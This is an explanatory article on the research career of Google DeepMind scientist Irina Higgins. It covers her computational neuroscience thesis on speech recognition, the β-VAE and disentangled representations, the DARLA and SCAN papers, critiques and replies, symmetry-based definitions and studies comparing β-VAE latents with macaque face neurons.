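# Irina Higgins: from neuroscience training to research at Google DeepMind

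## What did Irina Higgins study, and how did she come to DeepMind?

Irina Higgins is a researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. She became known for her work on disentangled representations, in which a neural network represents factors of a scene, such as shape, position and colour, separately. She now leads research there on AI for education and works under the name Irina Jurenka.

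Irina Higgins and Irina Jurenka appear to be the same person, because their biographies match. Higgins's biography on OxTalks, Oxford University's events listing, and Jurenka's on ASU+GSV Summit's *Irina Jurenka*, a speaker page from an education conference, both list an undergraduate award from the British Psychological Society, a first degree in experimental psychology at Westminster University and a doctorate at the Oxford Centre for Computational Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence. Both also mention side work during the doctorate on poker-playing AI, machine learning in finance, and speech recognition at Google Research. A Higgins biography on the seminar site World Wide describes this side work in exactly the same words as the Jurenka biography. None of these pages gives both names, so the identification is an inference, but it is hard to imagine two people at DeepMind with this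 record. The publication index dblp's *Irina Higgins* lists no papers under that name after 2023, which is also consistent with a change of name.

The information about the award also comes from these biographies, which speakers usually write themselves. Her Oxford work is easier to trace. In 2012 she published a paper with James Tromans and Simon Stringer on how a model of the visual system could recognise partly hidden objects from different angles. She then studied a similar problem in hearing, supervised by Stringer in experimental psychology and Jan Schnupp in physiology.

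### A model of the hearing brain

In her doctoral thesis, *Computational neuroscience of speech recognition*, Higgins (2015) studied the computations that let listeners recognise a word without effort, even though its pronunciation differs between speakers and usually varies each time the same person says it. Specifically, she looked for the smallest set of brain areas below the cortex that would let the primary auditory cortex, the first cortical region to handle sound, learn "good representations" of speech sounds.

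A representation is the internal description that a brain or a neural network forms of what it perceives. Higgins based her definition of a good representation on work by Horace Barlow from 1961. A good representation of a sound has to be informative about its class (which vowel, which word) however much the raw input varies. It also has to be less redundant and more compressed than the description in the auditory nerve, which carries signals from the ear to the brain.

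Her network had to find such descriptions by unsupervised learning, from the sounds alone. Some years later, on the Finding Genius Podcast, Higgins explained that in supervised learning every input comes with a teaching signal, so the designer knows what the model should produce and can correct its errors. In unsupervised learning there is only the data, and it is not obvious what the model should aim for. She suggested that one place to look for an answer is how the brain reformats the same information.

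The model was a spiking neural network, whose units send brief pulses as nerve cells do, and the timing of each pulse matters. Its connections changed by a rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. A connection grows stronger if a pulse reaches the receiving cell shortly before that cell fires, and weakens if the pulse arrives just afterwards. If s is the time the cell fires minus the time the pulse arrives, in milliseconds, the strengthening is proportional to e^(−s/15) when s is positive, and the weakening to e^(s/25) when s is negative, so a pulse that arrives long before or after the cell fires has almost no effect. Higgins also gave the connections random delays of up to 50 milliseconds, so that pulses from the beginning and end of a sound could reach the same cell together.

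With this rule, input patterns that overlap tend to drive the same output cell. If one version of a vowel resembles a second, and the second resembles a third, the cell can come to respond to all three. That only works if the network's inputs are more alike for versions of one vowel than for different vowels, and the auditory nerve makes this harder. A nerve fibre cannot fire as fast as a high-pitched sound vibrates, so fibres with similar tuning each fire at different, random peaks of the wave (the "volley principle"). Together they convey the pitch, but the same sound produces a different pattern of pulses every time. A pulse may appear in a neighbouring fibre, which Higgins called spatial jitter, or slightly early or late, which is temporal jitter.

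Higgins, Stringer and Schnupp first set out this part of the work in a 2016 preprint, *Auditory Nerve Stochasticity Impedes Auditory Category Learning*. The journal version, *A Computational Account of the Role of Cochlear Nucleus and Inferior Colliculus*, appeared in *Neural Computation* in 2018. In that paper, they synthesised twelve versions each of two vowels, "ee" and "ah", and played them to the model 200 times. They scored the similarity of the nerve's firing patterns from 0 to 1. Repeats of an identical "ee" scored only 0.45, hardly more than the 0.42 for patterns from different vowels.

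The model has two relay stations between the nerve and the cortex, and their wiring does not change with learning. In the first, the cochlear nucleus, "chopper" cells pool the signals of fibres with similar tuning, which evens out the spatial jitter. "Onset" cells fire only when many fibres across a wide range of frequencies fire at once, so they follow the basic pitch of the voice and supply a regular beat. "Primary-like" cells more or less copy the nerve's signals. The second station, the inferior colliculus, combines the signals from all three cell types. There, repeats of the same "ee" scored 0.9, compared with 0.67 for different vowels.

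To see whether this mattered for learning, the team measured how much information a single cortical cell's firing carried about which vowel was presented. The measure ranges from 0 bits, when the firing carries no information about the vowel, to 1 bit, when it always identifies the vowel.

| Version of the model | Most information in one cortical cell (bits) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 1.00 |
| Full model without onset cells | 0.93 |
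| Full model without primary-like cells | 0.89 |
| Nerve connected straight to the cortex | 0.57 |
| Full model without chopper cells | 0.36 |
| Four stages without the brain's detailed wiring | at most 0.28 |

The full model's best cells also reached 0.92 bits on new versions of the vowels, so it had not merely memorised the training sounds. Extra layers alone did not help, but that comparison is a little unfair because the researchers searched for the best settings for the full model and the direct connection, then averaged those settings for the plain four-stage network.

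Processing a signal cannot add information to it, so everything needed to tell "ee" from "ah" was already in the nerve before the relay stations. It was spread so thinly there that a classifier needed at least 80 nerve cells to tell the sounds apart, whereas after training one cortical cell was enough. In practice, a good representation keeps the same information but puts it in a form that the next stage can easily use.

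It is less certain how much of the result jitter explains. Removing the onset cells, which were supposed to deal with jitter in time, lowered the model's score by only 0.07 bits, while removing the choppers severely hurt its performance. Choppers also respond to the rhythm of a sound's loudness, which might have helped the cortex even if no jitter was removed. Higgins and colleagues rejected this as a full explanation because the model did worse with choppers but no onset cells. But it did only slightly worse, so the choppers' response to rhythm could still explain a good part of the gain. They granted that the causal link needed more work and proposed a test in real brains, where jitter should be much lower in the inferior colliculus than in the nerve.

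The second half of the thesis moved from vowels to words, and from what the cortex needs to how it might store what it has learned. A very simple code, in which a single cell either fired or stayed silent, had been enough for the two vowels, but spoken words take longer and vary more. In *Unsupervised learning of temporal features for word categorization*, Higgins, Stringer and Schnupp (2017) used recordings of 94 Americans saying "one" and "two". They trained the network on each speaker's first attempt and tested it on the second.

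At every stage of the model, the timing of pulses across many cells carried more information than the cells' average firing rates. The researchers attributed this to "polychronous groups", sets of cells that fire one after another in a fixed pattern, accurate to about a millisecond. In the last cortical layer, such patterns carried up to 0.52 bits about the word, more than twice as much as in the nerve. With twenty new speakers, the figure was only slightly lower, at 0.48 bits.

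The thesis summary describes the words as represented independently of the speaker, which is only partly true. Perfect recognition needs 1 bit of information. If the mistakes fell evenly on the two words, 0.52 bits would mean about 90% correct answers, compared with 50% for guessing. Searching for the groups directly would have taken too much computation, so Higgins and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the firing around sampled cells and took their success as a sign that the groups were there. The Oxford Foundation for Theoretical Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence (OFTNAI), which helped to pay for the vowel study, has a page for general readers called *the challenge of understanding the human auditory brain*. It presents the model as a possible prototype for speech recognition software that could handle noise and unfamiliar voices, though a network that separates two words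 most of the time was far from achieving this.

### From Oxford to DeepMind

Higgins was not sure she wanted to stay in academia. She said on the Finding Genius Podcast that she did about five internships during her doctorate and nearly went into finance as a quant, someone who builds mathematical models for trading. At the last moment, a friend suggested that she try technology companies instead. She applied to Google and got a research internship around the time Google bought DeepMind, when people there were excited about the acquisition. Her colleagues at Google recommended her to DeepMind. She said that once she had met the people and understood what they were doing, it was "a very easy choice".

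She gave no year for the move. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, which puts the internship at around that time, and her thesis dates from 2015. In *DeepMind’s Learnings in Developing an AI Tutor*, an interview for Michael Horn's education newsletter, she said she had joined "10 years ago". The interview page is undated, but she also said she had started her education project around three years before. Her biographies place that project after her work on reasoning in language models, and the last preprint on reasoning that dblp lists for her is from November 2022. These details are consistent with an interview in about 2025 and an arrival in about 2015. The estimate is rough because both of her figures are round and people often change projects before their last paper on the old one comes out.

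Her publications are firmer evidence of when she joined DeepMind. Her first paper with DeepMind colleagues appeared in June 2016, and research of that kind takes months. The preprint on vowels went online the same month with only her Oxford address, so the addresses on her hearing papers don't reliably show where she was working. The best estimate is that she joined in 2015, though late 2014 or early 2016 would also fit.

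Higgins told Horn that DeepMind was then a very small group and "incredibly academic". She joined as a research scientist to do basic AI research and publish it. On the podcast she described the company as a mix of academia and industry with a single long-term goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI). She defined AGI as an AI that can do almost any task at least as well as a human.

Higgins's research on the auditory nerve was relevant to the work at DeepMind. At the time of the podcast, around 2020, the best-known successes of AI came from supervised learning or from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Higgins thought the resulting systems were brittle. A little noise in an image could cause errors in a program that beat people at recognising pictures. She wanted to work out what a network should represent internally so that it could handle many tasks, and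 she looked to the brain for clues, much as she had in her thesis. She also hoped such a network would be easier for people to understand.

That first paper, *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (June 2016), applied the question to images instead of sounds. Her co-authors included Loic Matthey and Alexander Lerchner, with whom she later developed the β-VAE, the network she became known for.

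## What did she build with Loic Matthey, Alexander Lerchner and Matthew Botvinick?

Higgins, Loic Matthey, Alexander Lerchner, Matthew Botvinick and others built the β-VAE, a model that learns disentangled representations of images without labels. The group then used it to process visual input for a game-playing agent and to teach a program words for what is in an image.

Matthey and Lerchner were her most frequent co-authors. dblp lists both of them on the same nine works with her, from the June 2016 preprint to a conference paper in 2020, including nearly all her papers on disentangling from those years. Lerchner is the last author on seven of the nine and Higgins on the other two. In machine-learning papers, the last author is usually the senior researcher. Botvinick co-wrote four of the nine between 2017 and 2019. dblp lists nothing by her with any of the three after 2020.

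### The β-VAE

The preprint *Early Visual Concept Learning* (2016) argued that a network would learn separate factors under constraints borrowed from neuroscience. One of these, reducing redundancy, also appeared in her thesis. *β-VAE* (2017), by Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, presented the method under its present name at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

The network is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which has two halves. The encoder looks at an image and describes it with a handful of internal numbers, the latents. It doesn't give each latent an exact value, only a mean μ and a spread σ. The model draws a random value from that range for every latent, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from the values drawn. Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity as large as possible:

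L = E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the image and z is the set of latents. The first term is the expected log-likelihood of the original image given the latents, which is high when the decoder rebuilds the image well. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image, q(z|x), is from p(z), a fixed standard normal distribution in which every latent has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With β = 1 this is an ordinary VAE, and the new step was to set β above 1.

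The second term penalizes the information a latent carries. A latent with mean 0 and spread 1 for every image incurs no penalty, but it gives the decoder no information about the image. A useful latent needs a mean that differs between images or a smaller spread, and either one adds to the penalty. For one latent with mean μ and spread σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

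Suppose a latent encodes horizontal position with a spread of 0.1, and its means have an average square of 0.99 across the dataset. Its KL divergence from the prior averages ½(0.99 + 0.01 − 1 − ln 0.01), or about 2.3 nats, which is roughly the information needed to pick one of ten positions. An ordinary VAE does better using the latent if this improves the reconstruction term by more than 2.3 nats, and does better switching it off otherwise. At β = 4, the threshold rises to 9.2 nats.

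To measure the result, the team generated 737,280 small images of a heart, an oval or a square, varying the position, size and rotation. They took pairs of images that shared one factor, such as size, and differed at random in the others. If one latent encodes only size, it should barely change between two images of the same size. The team averaged the differences in each latent over many pairs and used a simple linear classifier to identify the shared factor from those averages. The classifier's accuracy was the disentanglement score.

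| Method | Disentanglement score |
|---|---|
| DC-IGN, which needs some labels | 99.3% |
| β-VAE with β = 4 | 99.2% |
| Principal component analysis | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN, another method without labels | 73.5% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.6% |
| Raw pixels | 45.8% |

The β-VAE scored as well as a method that used labels, but the scoring was generous. Principal component analysis, an old linear technique, beat both InfoGAN and the ordinary VAE, even though the paper notes that principal components don't generally line up with the real factors. Higgins and her co-authors called their model's representation "good (while not perfect)". It had one latent each for horizontal position, vertical position and size, and two for rotation, but they named none for shape.

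They had to judge the results by eye for photographs of faces and pictures of chairs, changing one latent at a time and looking at the rebuilt image. They found latents for skin colour, chair width and the style of chair legs. The model also generated an armchair with a round office-chair base, a combination that did not exist in the dataset.

The right β depends on the data and the network. If β is too low, the latents mix factors. If it is too high, the model has too little room for all the factors and has to squeeze several into one latent. The paper suggested choosing β with the help of a few labels, or by eye.

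### Why it separates factors and blurs images

It was still unclear why the latents should line up with factors that people recognise. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues proposed a two-step explanation in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018).

A high β favours wide, overlapping distributions because they incur a smaller penalty. When two images overlap in a latent, the decoder can reconstruct one as the other. This error is smaller if the images look alike, so training places similar images next to each other. This makes the latents smooth, but a smooth latent could still mix size with position.

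Some factors also matter more than others for rebuilding an image. If the decoder puts a small shape a few pixels out of place, nearly every pixel of the shape is wrong, whereas a slightly wrong size affects only the edge. Position is therefore worth encoding more precisely than size. The encoder sets a separate spread for each latent, so it can only give two factors different precision by putting them in different latents.

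To test this, the researchers gave a simplified model the true factors of each image and slowly raised the amount of information it could pass on. They used dSprites, the new name for the set of shapes (Matthey is the first of its four listed authors). Below 5 nats the model kept only position. It added size at around 6 nats, then shape and rotation, and at about 24 nats the images were nearly perfect. So some factors are more valuable than others, but this model didn't have to discover them. A small comparison gave more direct evidence. On images of a single blob in different places, an ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four latents, while a β-VAE used exactly two.

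The blur has the same cause. Fine details change few pixels, so they add little to the reconstruction term and the model drops them. Burgess and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed price with a target amount of information, C, and penalised the model for missing it in either direction:

L = E[log p(x|z)] − γ · |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|

They set γ to 1,000 and raised C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. The model could then learn position first and add the other factors one by one. On coloured shapes it kept the factors separate, and its reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals.

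### DARLA: seeing before acting

In *DARLA*, Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017) tested whether separate latents help with zero-shot transfer, where an agent has to perform in a changed setting without any further training there. In their example, an agent earns rewards for picking up oranges but sees them only in blue rooms. It may learn to value the combination of orange and blue room, and fail when the oranges are in a red room. If separate latents represent the fruit and the room's colour, the agent can learn to ignore the room's colour.

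DARLA learns in two stages, and the third is the test:

1. A β-VAE learns to see from images alone, with no rewards.
2. The researchers freeze the β-VAE, and the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, using the latents as its input.
3. The agent goes into the changed setting with no further training.

In DeepMind Lab, a 3D game environment, the agent had to collect cans and balloons and avoid hats and cakes. During the second stage it saw hats and cans only in a green room, and it was then tested with them in a pink one. A plain β-VAE blurred the objects away completely, so the team trained it to match the features of another network instead of the pixels. In another task, a robot arm learned to reach for an object in simulation and then had to do so in the real world.

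The table gives the average reward per attempt in the changed setting. DQN, A3C and episodic control are three different reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| Agent | Game, DQN | Game, A3C | Game, episodic control | Real robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separate training of vision | 1.9 | 5.3 | −0.4 | 94.6 |
| β-VAE vision with mixed factors | 3.5 | 15.7 | 5.7 | 60.0 |
| DARLA | 10.3 | 19.7 | 11.4 | 108.2 |

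The paper's headline figure is a median improvement of 270%, which matches the A3C result in the game (from 5.3 to 19.7). On the real arm, the gain over the ordinary agent was only about 14%. The test in the game was also a little easier than it sounds, because the β-VAE had already been trained on images of every object in both rooms during the first stage, so only the agent's choice of actions had to carry over to a new combination. The version with mixed factors was trained on the same images, though, and it did worse in every column.

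### SCAN: learning words for what it sees

In *SCAN*, Higgins, Sonnerat and colleagues (2017) used the same kind of vision to learn concepts from a few labelled examples. They treated a concept as a list of factors that matter, with the rest left open. For example, an apple might be small, round and red, in any light or position.

SCAN adds a second VAE, which takes words as its input and has the same number of latents as the vision network. Training pushes the word's distribution to cover the latents of all the example images. If the examples share a wall colour but differ in floor colour, the latent for wall colour stays narrow, while the one for floor colour widens until it covers everything and drops out of the concept. When the team taught SCAN "cyan wall" with increasingly varied examples, the number of narrow latents fell from six to four and then to two, which encoded the wall's hue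 and brightness.

The main experiment used rooms with one object each. The walls, floor and object could each be any of 16 colours, and the object was a hat, an ice lolly or a suitcase. SCAN learned 133 of 18,883 possible concepts from ten pictures each. The researchers then had it generate pictures of 50 concepts outside that set, and a separate classifier checked whether the pictures matched. SCAN scored 0.79, compared with 0.69 for TrELBO and 0.68 for JMVAE, two rival models. SCAN scored only 0.36 when it used an ordinary VAE (β = 1) for vision. The scoring was lenient about colours, since an answer counted as correct if the right colour was among the classifier's top three guesses.

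SCAN could also combine concepts with three operators. AND joins two concepts, IN COMMON keeps what they share, and IGNORE removes one from the other. SCAN learned each operator from ten instructions, with 20 pictures per instruction. When the models had to form the 50 new concepts with these operators, SCAN's accuracy stayed at 0.79, while JMVAE's fell to 0.61 and TrELBO's to 0.37.

A further test on celebrity photographs showed that SCAN also learns the prejudices in its labels. It applied "attractive" mostly to young white women.

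### The objection

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) disputed the basis of this work in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They proved that unsupervised learning of disentangled representations is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data.

For example, suppose two independent latents with standard normal distributions, a and b, encode size and position. If we replace them with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, the new latents are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that first undoes the mixing produces the same images with the same probabilities, but a change in size now alters both latents. Someone who has only the images can't tell which version is right. Locatello and colleagues showed that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any two or more independent latents with a probability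 density, not just normal ones.

The theorem means that the β-VAE's results depended on something besides the data, not that they were wrong. The explanation by Burgess and colleagues suggests that this was the separate spread for each latent, together with the fact that some factors affect more pixels than others. Locatello and colleagues accepted that real data may have a structure that suitable assumptions can exploit.

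Their experiment was more worrying in practice. They trained over 12,000 models, using six methods (including the β-VAE) on seven datasets, with six settings per method and 50 random starting points per setting. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. When they chose a setting by its score on one dataset and used it on another with a different measure, the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one 54.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

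They also doubted that disentangling was useful. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably learn a later task from fewer examples. They said it was unclear whether disentanglement was the reason for earlier successes, including DARLA and SCAN.

Higgins's group had some evidence that separating factors helps, since the versions with mixed factors did worse in both papers. But the researchers produced those versions by lowering β, which also lets more information through. On the robot arm, DARLA's vision used 8 of its 32 latents, while the mixed version used all 32. The advantage might come partly from discarding detail and not only from separating factors. The evidence that separating factors doesn't help is also weak, because most models in the large experiment were not well disentangled, as Locatello and colleagues themselves pointed out.

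### The replies

Higgins, Matthey and Lerchner co-wrote a direct reply on the problem of choosing a model, *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019). They and their co-authors accepted the theorem and relied on later theoretical work by Michal Rolinek and colleagues, which traced the β-VAE's success to details of how VAEs are built. According to that work, models that disentangle a given dataset should all learn the same latents, apart from their order and sign, while models that fail should each mix the factors in a different way.

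One way to test for disentanglement without labels is to train the same network many times from different random starts, compare the models in pairs, and check whether each active latent in one has a single close match in the other. A model whose latents match those of the others in this way is probably disentangled. The team tried this on 5,400 models, many of which Locatello and colleagues had trained and shared. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with rankings by measures that use labels, or 0.60 when the team compared models across all settings. The measures that use labels correlated with each other at 0.67, so the new method came fairly close.

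The ranking also tracked how useful the models were. Its correlation with the fairness of classifiers built on the models was 0.8, compared with 0.72 for the measures that used labels. An agent that learned from the best-ranked model's latents needed about 66% fewer steps to reach a 90% success rate than one that learned from the worst-ranked model's.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can find the good models without labels, but Duan and colleagues acknowledge its limits. The method can't identify a single good model among bad ones, and it may select a model that has cleanly separated some of the factors but missed others. It also requires many training runs, and it only works if disentangled models resemble each other more than the rest do, which may not be true of other kinds of network.

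The theorem does not specify which assumptions to build in. Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022), in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, proposed taking them from physics. They argued that a representation should reflect symmetry transformations, which are changes that alter one aspect of the world and leave the others the same, such as moving an object. Because the tasks people care about involve physical things, this is a better reason for an assumption than success on pictures of hearts and squares. But it does not help a researcher choose which of 50 trained models to keep. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) still called that an open problem three years after Duan's method came out, and offered another method.

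## Why did she turn to physics and the brain, and what did she say general AI needs?

Higgins turned to physics for a rule about which factors a network should separate, and to the brain because it is the only working example of general intelligence. She argued publicly that more data and larger networks would not be enough for AGI, and that AI needed a better training objective.

She developed the physics side with two DeepMind colleagues, Danilo Rezende and Sébastien Racanière. Rezende, who now works at the Ellison Institute of Technology, has two degrees in physics and a doctorate in computational neuroscience, according to the institute's page *AI & Robotics Institute*. He was also one of the inventors of the VAE, the kind of network Higgins had adapted. Racanière's papers, listed in *Sébastien Racanière*, include work on geometry and the physics of quarks, which suggests that he contributed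 much of the mathematics. The three of them wrote the 2022 review of symmetry, building on a definition they had published with four others in 2018.

### A rule borrowed from physics

In 1915 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that every conservation law in physics comes from a continuous symmetry. Energy stays constant, for example, because the laws of physics do not change over time. Physicists have since used symmetries to predict things nobody had seen. In 1962 Murray Gell-Mann used a symmetrical arrangement of the known particles to predict a new one, the Ω⁻, and experimenters found it two years later.

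In the review, Higgins and colleagues noted that people have words for rocks and water, which stay the same thing when they move, but no words for arbitrary regions of space.

Symmetry is also relevant to how a network should handle information about position or lighting. A network that only has to recognise objects can discard this information, since an apple is the same apple on a table or in a bag. But a general system may need it for later tasks that can't be predicted. The review therefore favoured representations that keep the information and store each kind separately.

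### The 2018 definition

In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) gave what they called the first formal definition of disentangling. It starts with the symmetry transformations of the world, which form a group, meaning a set of changes that you can combine and undo. Some groups split into subgroups that act independently, so that every change combines one change from each subgroup, in any order. A representation is disentangled if it splits in the same way, with each part changing under only one subgroup.

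Their example is an object on a grid. Suppose the grid has 12 columns and 12 rows, and the object can have any of 12 colours arranged in a circle. The object can move sideways, move up or down, or change to the next colour. If it leaves the grid on one side, it comes back on the opposite side. These three kinds of change form three subgroups, because moving the object does not affect its colour, and moving it sideways does not affect its row.

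One disentangled representation of this world is a set of three clocks, for the column, the row and the colour. A step to the right moves the hand of the first clock forward by an hour and leaves the other two alone. After 12 steps, the hand and the object are both back where they started. For column x, row y and colour c, the representation is:

f(x, y, c) = (e^(2πix/12), e^(2πiy/12), e^(2πic/12))

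Each term is the position of one clock hand, written as a complex number. A step multiplies one term by e^(2πi/12), which turns that hand by 30 degrees. The general condition, for any change g and any state of the world w, is:

f(g·w) = g·f(w)

In other words, changing the world and then representing it gives the same result as representing it first and then changing the representation.

Describing a clock hand takes two ordinary numbers, so this representation uses six latents for three factors. The definition allows that, whereas most earlier work, including the β-VAE paper, had assumed one latent per factor. When the team trained a later version of the β-VAE on a world like this, the model separated the three factors but placed each along a line instead of a loop, so neighbouring positions on either side of the grid's edge ended up far apart.

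Whether a representation counts as disentangled depends on how you split the group, and there can be several ways to split it. For example, you can also reach every combination of column and colour with the steps "move right" and "move right and take the next colour". A representation with one clock for the colour and another for the column minus the colour would then count as disentangled, even though the second clock mixes position with colour. Higgins and colleagues called such splits unnatural and left avoiding them to future work. With this definition, a researcher who already knows the right split can explain exactly what is wrong with mixed latents, but Locatello's theorem still applies.

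### Why 3D rotation does not split into angles

Under the definition, an object's rotation can't be described by three separate angles, one for each axis, because the order of the turns matters.

The same two turns can leave an arrow pointing in different directions, depending on their order. Turning an upright arrow 90 degrees around the left–right axis lays it along the front–back axis, and a 90-degree turn around the front–back axis then only spins it in place. In the opposite order, the turn around the front–back axis lays the arrow along the left–right axis, and the other turn only spins it in place.

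The order of 3D rotations about different axes affects the result. A representation with a separate part for each axis can't capture this, because changes to separate parts give the same result in any order. All 3D rotations therefore have to share one part of the representation, although that part can still be separate from colour. This means that failing to find three independent angles is not an error in a model.

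### Does an agent have to act?

Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, objected that nobody can learn this kind of representation from still images alone. Suppose an object's colour cycles from red to green to blue in one world, and from red to blue to green in another. Both worlds produce the same set of pictures, so an agent can only tell them apart by changing the colour and seeing what comes next.

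This objection applies more to learning from unordered images, as the β-VAE does, than to the definition. Higgins and colleagues had suggested that agents could find useful splits by acting. For example, gravity makes vertical movements behave differently from horizontal ones.

The experiments by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also show that a model can learn a good deal from still images. In a simple world with one round agent on a flat plane, a model from the β-VAE family found the agent's two coordinates from images alone. A second network, trained on the agent's moves, was needed to learn how each move changes those coordinates, including the jump from one edge to the other. The model trained on still images used only two of its four latents, while a model trained on moves learned the full clock-like version, which needs four latents for the two coordinates.

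Pfau, Higgins and colleagues (2020) found a partial way to do without actions. In *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion*, they showed that a program can find the split from observations alone if it knows the true distances between those observations and each factor has a suitable kind of curvature. If you slide an arrow around a closed loop on a sphere without twisting it, it can come back pointing in a different direction. When several curved factors vary together, such loops only mix directions that belong to the same factor, so the program can separate the factors by finding which directions never mix.

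The method works for 3D rotation, which had seemed the hardest case, but not for movement across a flat surface such as a grid, which lacks the required curvature. Pfau and colleagues left open how a program could learn the true distances from raw data, which is a large part of the problem.

Higgins, Racanière and Rezende also worked on how things move. With Toth, Jaegle and colleagues, they wrote *Hamiltonian Generative Networks* (2019), which describes a network trained on image sequences of simulated systems, such as a pendulum. The network learned to infer an abstract position and momentum from the images, then predict the motion with Hamilton's equations, which derive it from the system's energy. It could run the motion forwards or backwards, and faster or slower.

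### Single neurons and single latents

If separating factors helps general intelligence, the brain might do it too. Higgins, Chang and colleagues looked for evidence of this in a face patch, a small area of the visual cortex that responds mainly to faces, and reported their results in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021). They reused recordings of 159 neurons in two macaques that had looked at 2,100 photographs of human faces, each for 150 milliseconds at a time.

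The team trained β-VAEs on mirror images of nearly all the same photographs. They then fitted a regression for each neuron that predicted its firing from all of a model's latents. They gave the neuron a high alignment score if one latent received nearly all the weight, and a low score if the prediction relied on many latents equally.

They compared the β-VAE with eight other models: two versions of VGG (a large image-recognition network), a classifier with the β-VAE's own encoder, an ordinary VAE, a plain autoencoder, two older linear methods and the active appearance model. Researchers had largely designed the active appearance model by hand for faces, and it had been the best account of these neurons. The β-VAE had a higher average alignment score than any of them.

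Two checks make this result more convincing. When the researchers replaced the neurons with random mixtures of them, the β-VAE's score fell sharply, so its latents matched individual neurons and not just the information in the whole group. They also trained 400 β-VAEs and scored them with the label-free ranking method that Duan had developed with Higgins and others. These scores had a correlation of 0.96 with alignment. The relationship held among models with the same β, so it was not only a side effect of how much information each model let through.

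The team then tried to reconstruct faces that the models had not seen in training. They estimated each latent from a single matching neuron and passed the estimates to the decoder. This took 12 neurons for the β-VAE, 27 for the ordinary VAE and 30 for the plain autoencoder. The other two models were better than the β-VAE at reproducing images directly, so Higgins and colleagues concluded, as her thesis had also suggested, that the form of a representation can matter more than how much information it contains.

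The match covers only part of the neurons' activity. The β-VAE found about a dozen factors, too few to describe a face fully, and the complete active appearance model explains more of the neurons' activity overall. A single latent explained more than half as much as all 50 units of that model for only about 10% of the neurons. The meaning of the latents was also not always clear. When 300 people chose from 17 options for each latent, an average of 32% agreed on the same label, compared with 12% expected by chance.

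The match also doesn't show how the brain learns, since the β-VAE might end up with similar factors even if it learns in a different way. Higgins and colleagues said only that it was plausible that the visual system has the same objective, and they had tested only faces seen from the front.

Later work raises doubts about which factors the neurons encode. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022) made new monkey faces by swapping eyes, mouths and other parts between photographs. They recorded 208 face-selective neurons in the same face patch and one other, and most responded mainly to a single local feature. One neuron preferred a particular monkey's eyes, whatever face or background surrounded them. This fits the idea that each neuron encodes one factor, but eyes are a local feature, while age and gender affect the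 whole face. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing* applied a similar model to people and also reports that the model's latents did not seem to capture details such as the size and position of the eyes.

Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that many face cells change what they respond to roughly 100 milliseconds after a face appears. The cells first help to detect a face, and then to tell faces apart. The 2021 study combined the two stages because it counted all the pulses between 50 and 350 milliseconds. Most of that period comes after the switch, so the β-VAE's match may mainly reflect the second stage, but the study did not test this.

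There is now also a theory of why one neuron might encode one factor. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) proved that this arrangement is best under certain conditions, including firing rates that cannot go below zero and a pressure to save energy. They cited the face study as consistent with such a code. Their own test on macaques provided weaker evidence. Neurons that were easier to interpret in one monkey were slightly more likely to have a close counterpart in another, but the correlations (0.16 and 0.14) were not statistically significant.

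### What she said general AI needs

In the abstract for an undated Oxford talk, *What is disentangling and does intelligence need it?*, Higgins wrote that AI was still far from the generality, robustness and data efficiency of biological intelligence. Most networks learn their representations as a by-product of training on a task. She suggested that the gap might narrow if researchers trained networks without labels, explicitly to form good representations.

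On the Finding Genius Podcast, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Higgins disagreed with researchers who thought they could build AGI by combining enough narrow systems, each very good at one task. She said the world is too complex for anyone to build enough of them. She preferred to look for what different tasks have in common.

She saw generalisation as the test of progress. Pong and Breakout look different, but a person can see that both involve keeping a ball in play with a paddle, and quickly applies the skill from one to the other. She said that an algorithm that could do this as well as people would be a significant breakthrough. She also pointed out that a program trained to find cats and dogs might be unable to identify the colour of the sky.

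Higgins said that AGI was probably still quite far off and would need "another breakthrough". A model depends on its data, its architecture and its objective, which is what it is trained to achieve. She thought the objective mattered most, and that the missing piece was an objective for unsupervised learning, which is harder to choose than one based on labels or rewards. She added that Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, had all recently said that the future of AI lay in unsupervised or self-supervised learning.

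The interviewer then asked what the systems of the time could do with unlimited data and computing power. Higgins expected them to become very good at repetitive tasks that people do quickly and without much thought. She thought they would still struggle with anything that needed abstract reasoning, such as solving a maths problem or working out how best to run a democracy.

She did not discuss catastrophic risk, alignment or regulation in the interview, and the abstract of the Oxford talk does not mention them.

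### How her case has held up

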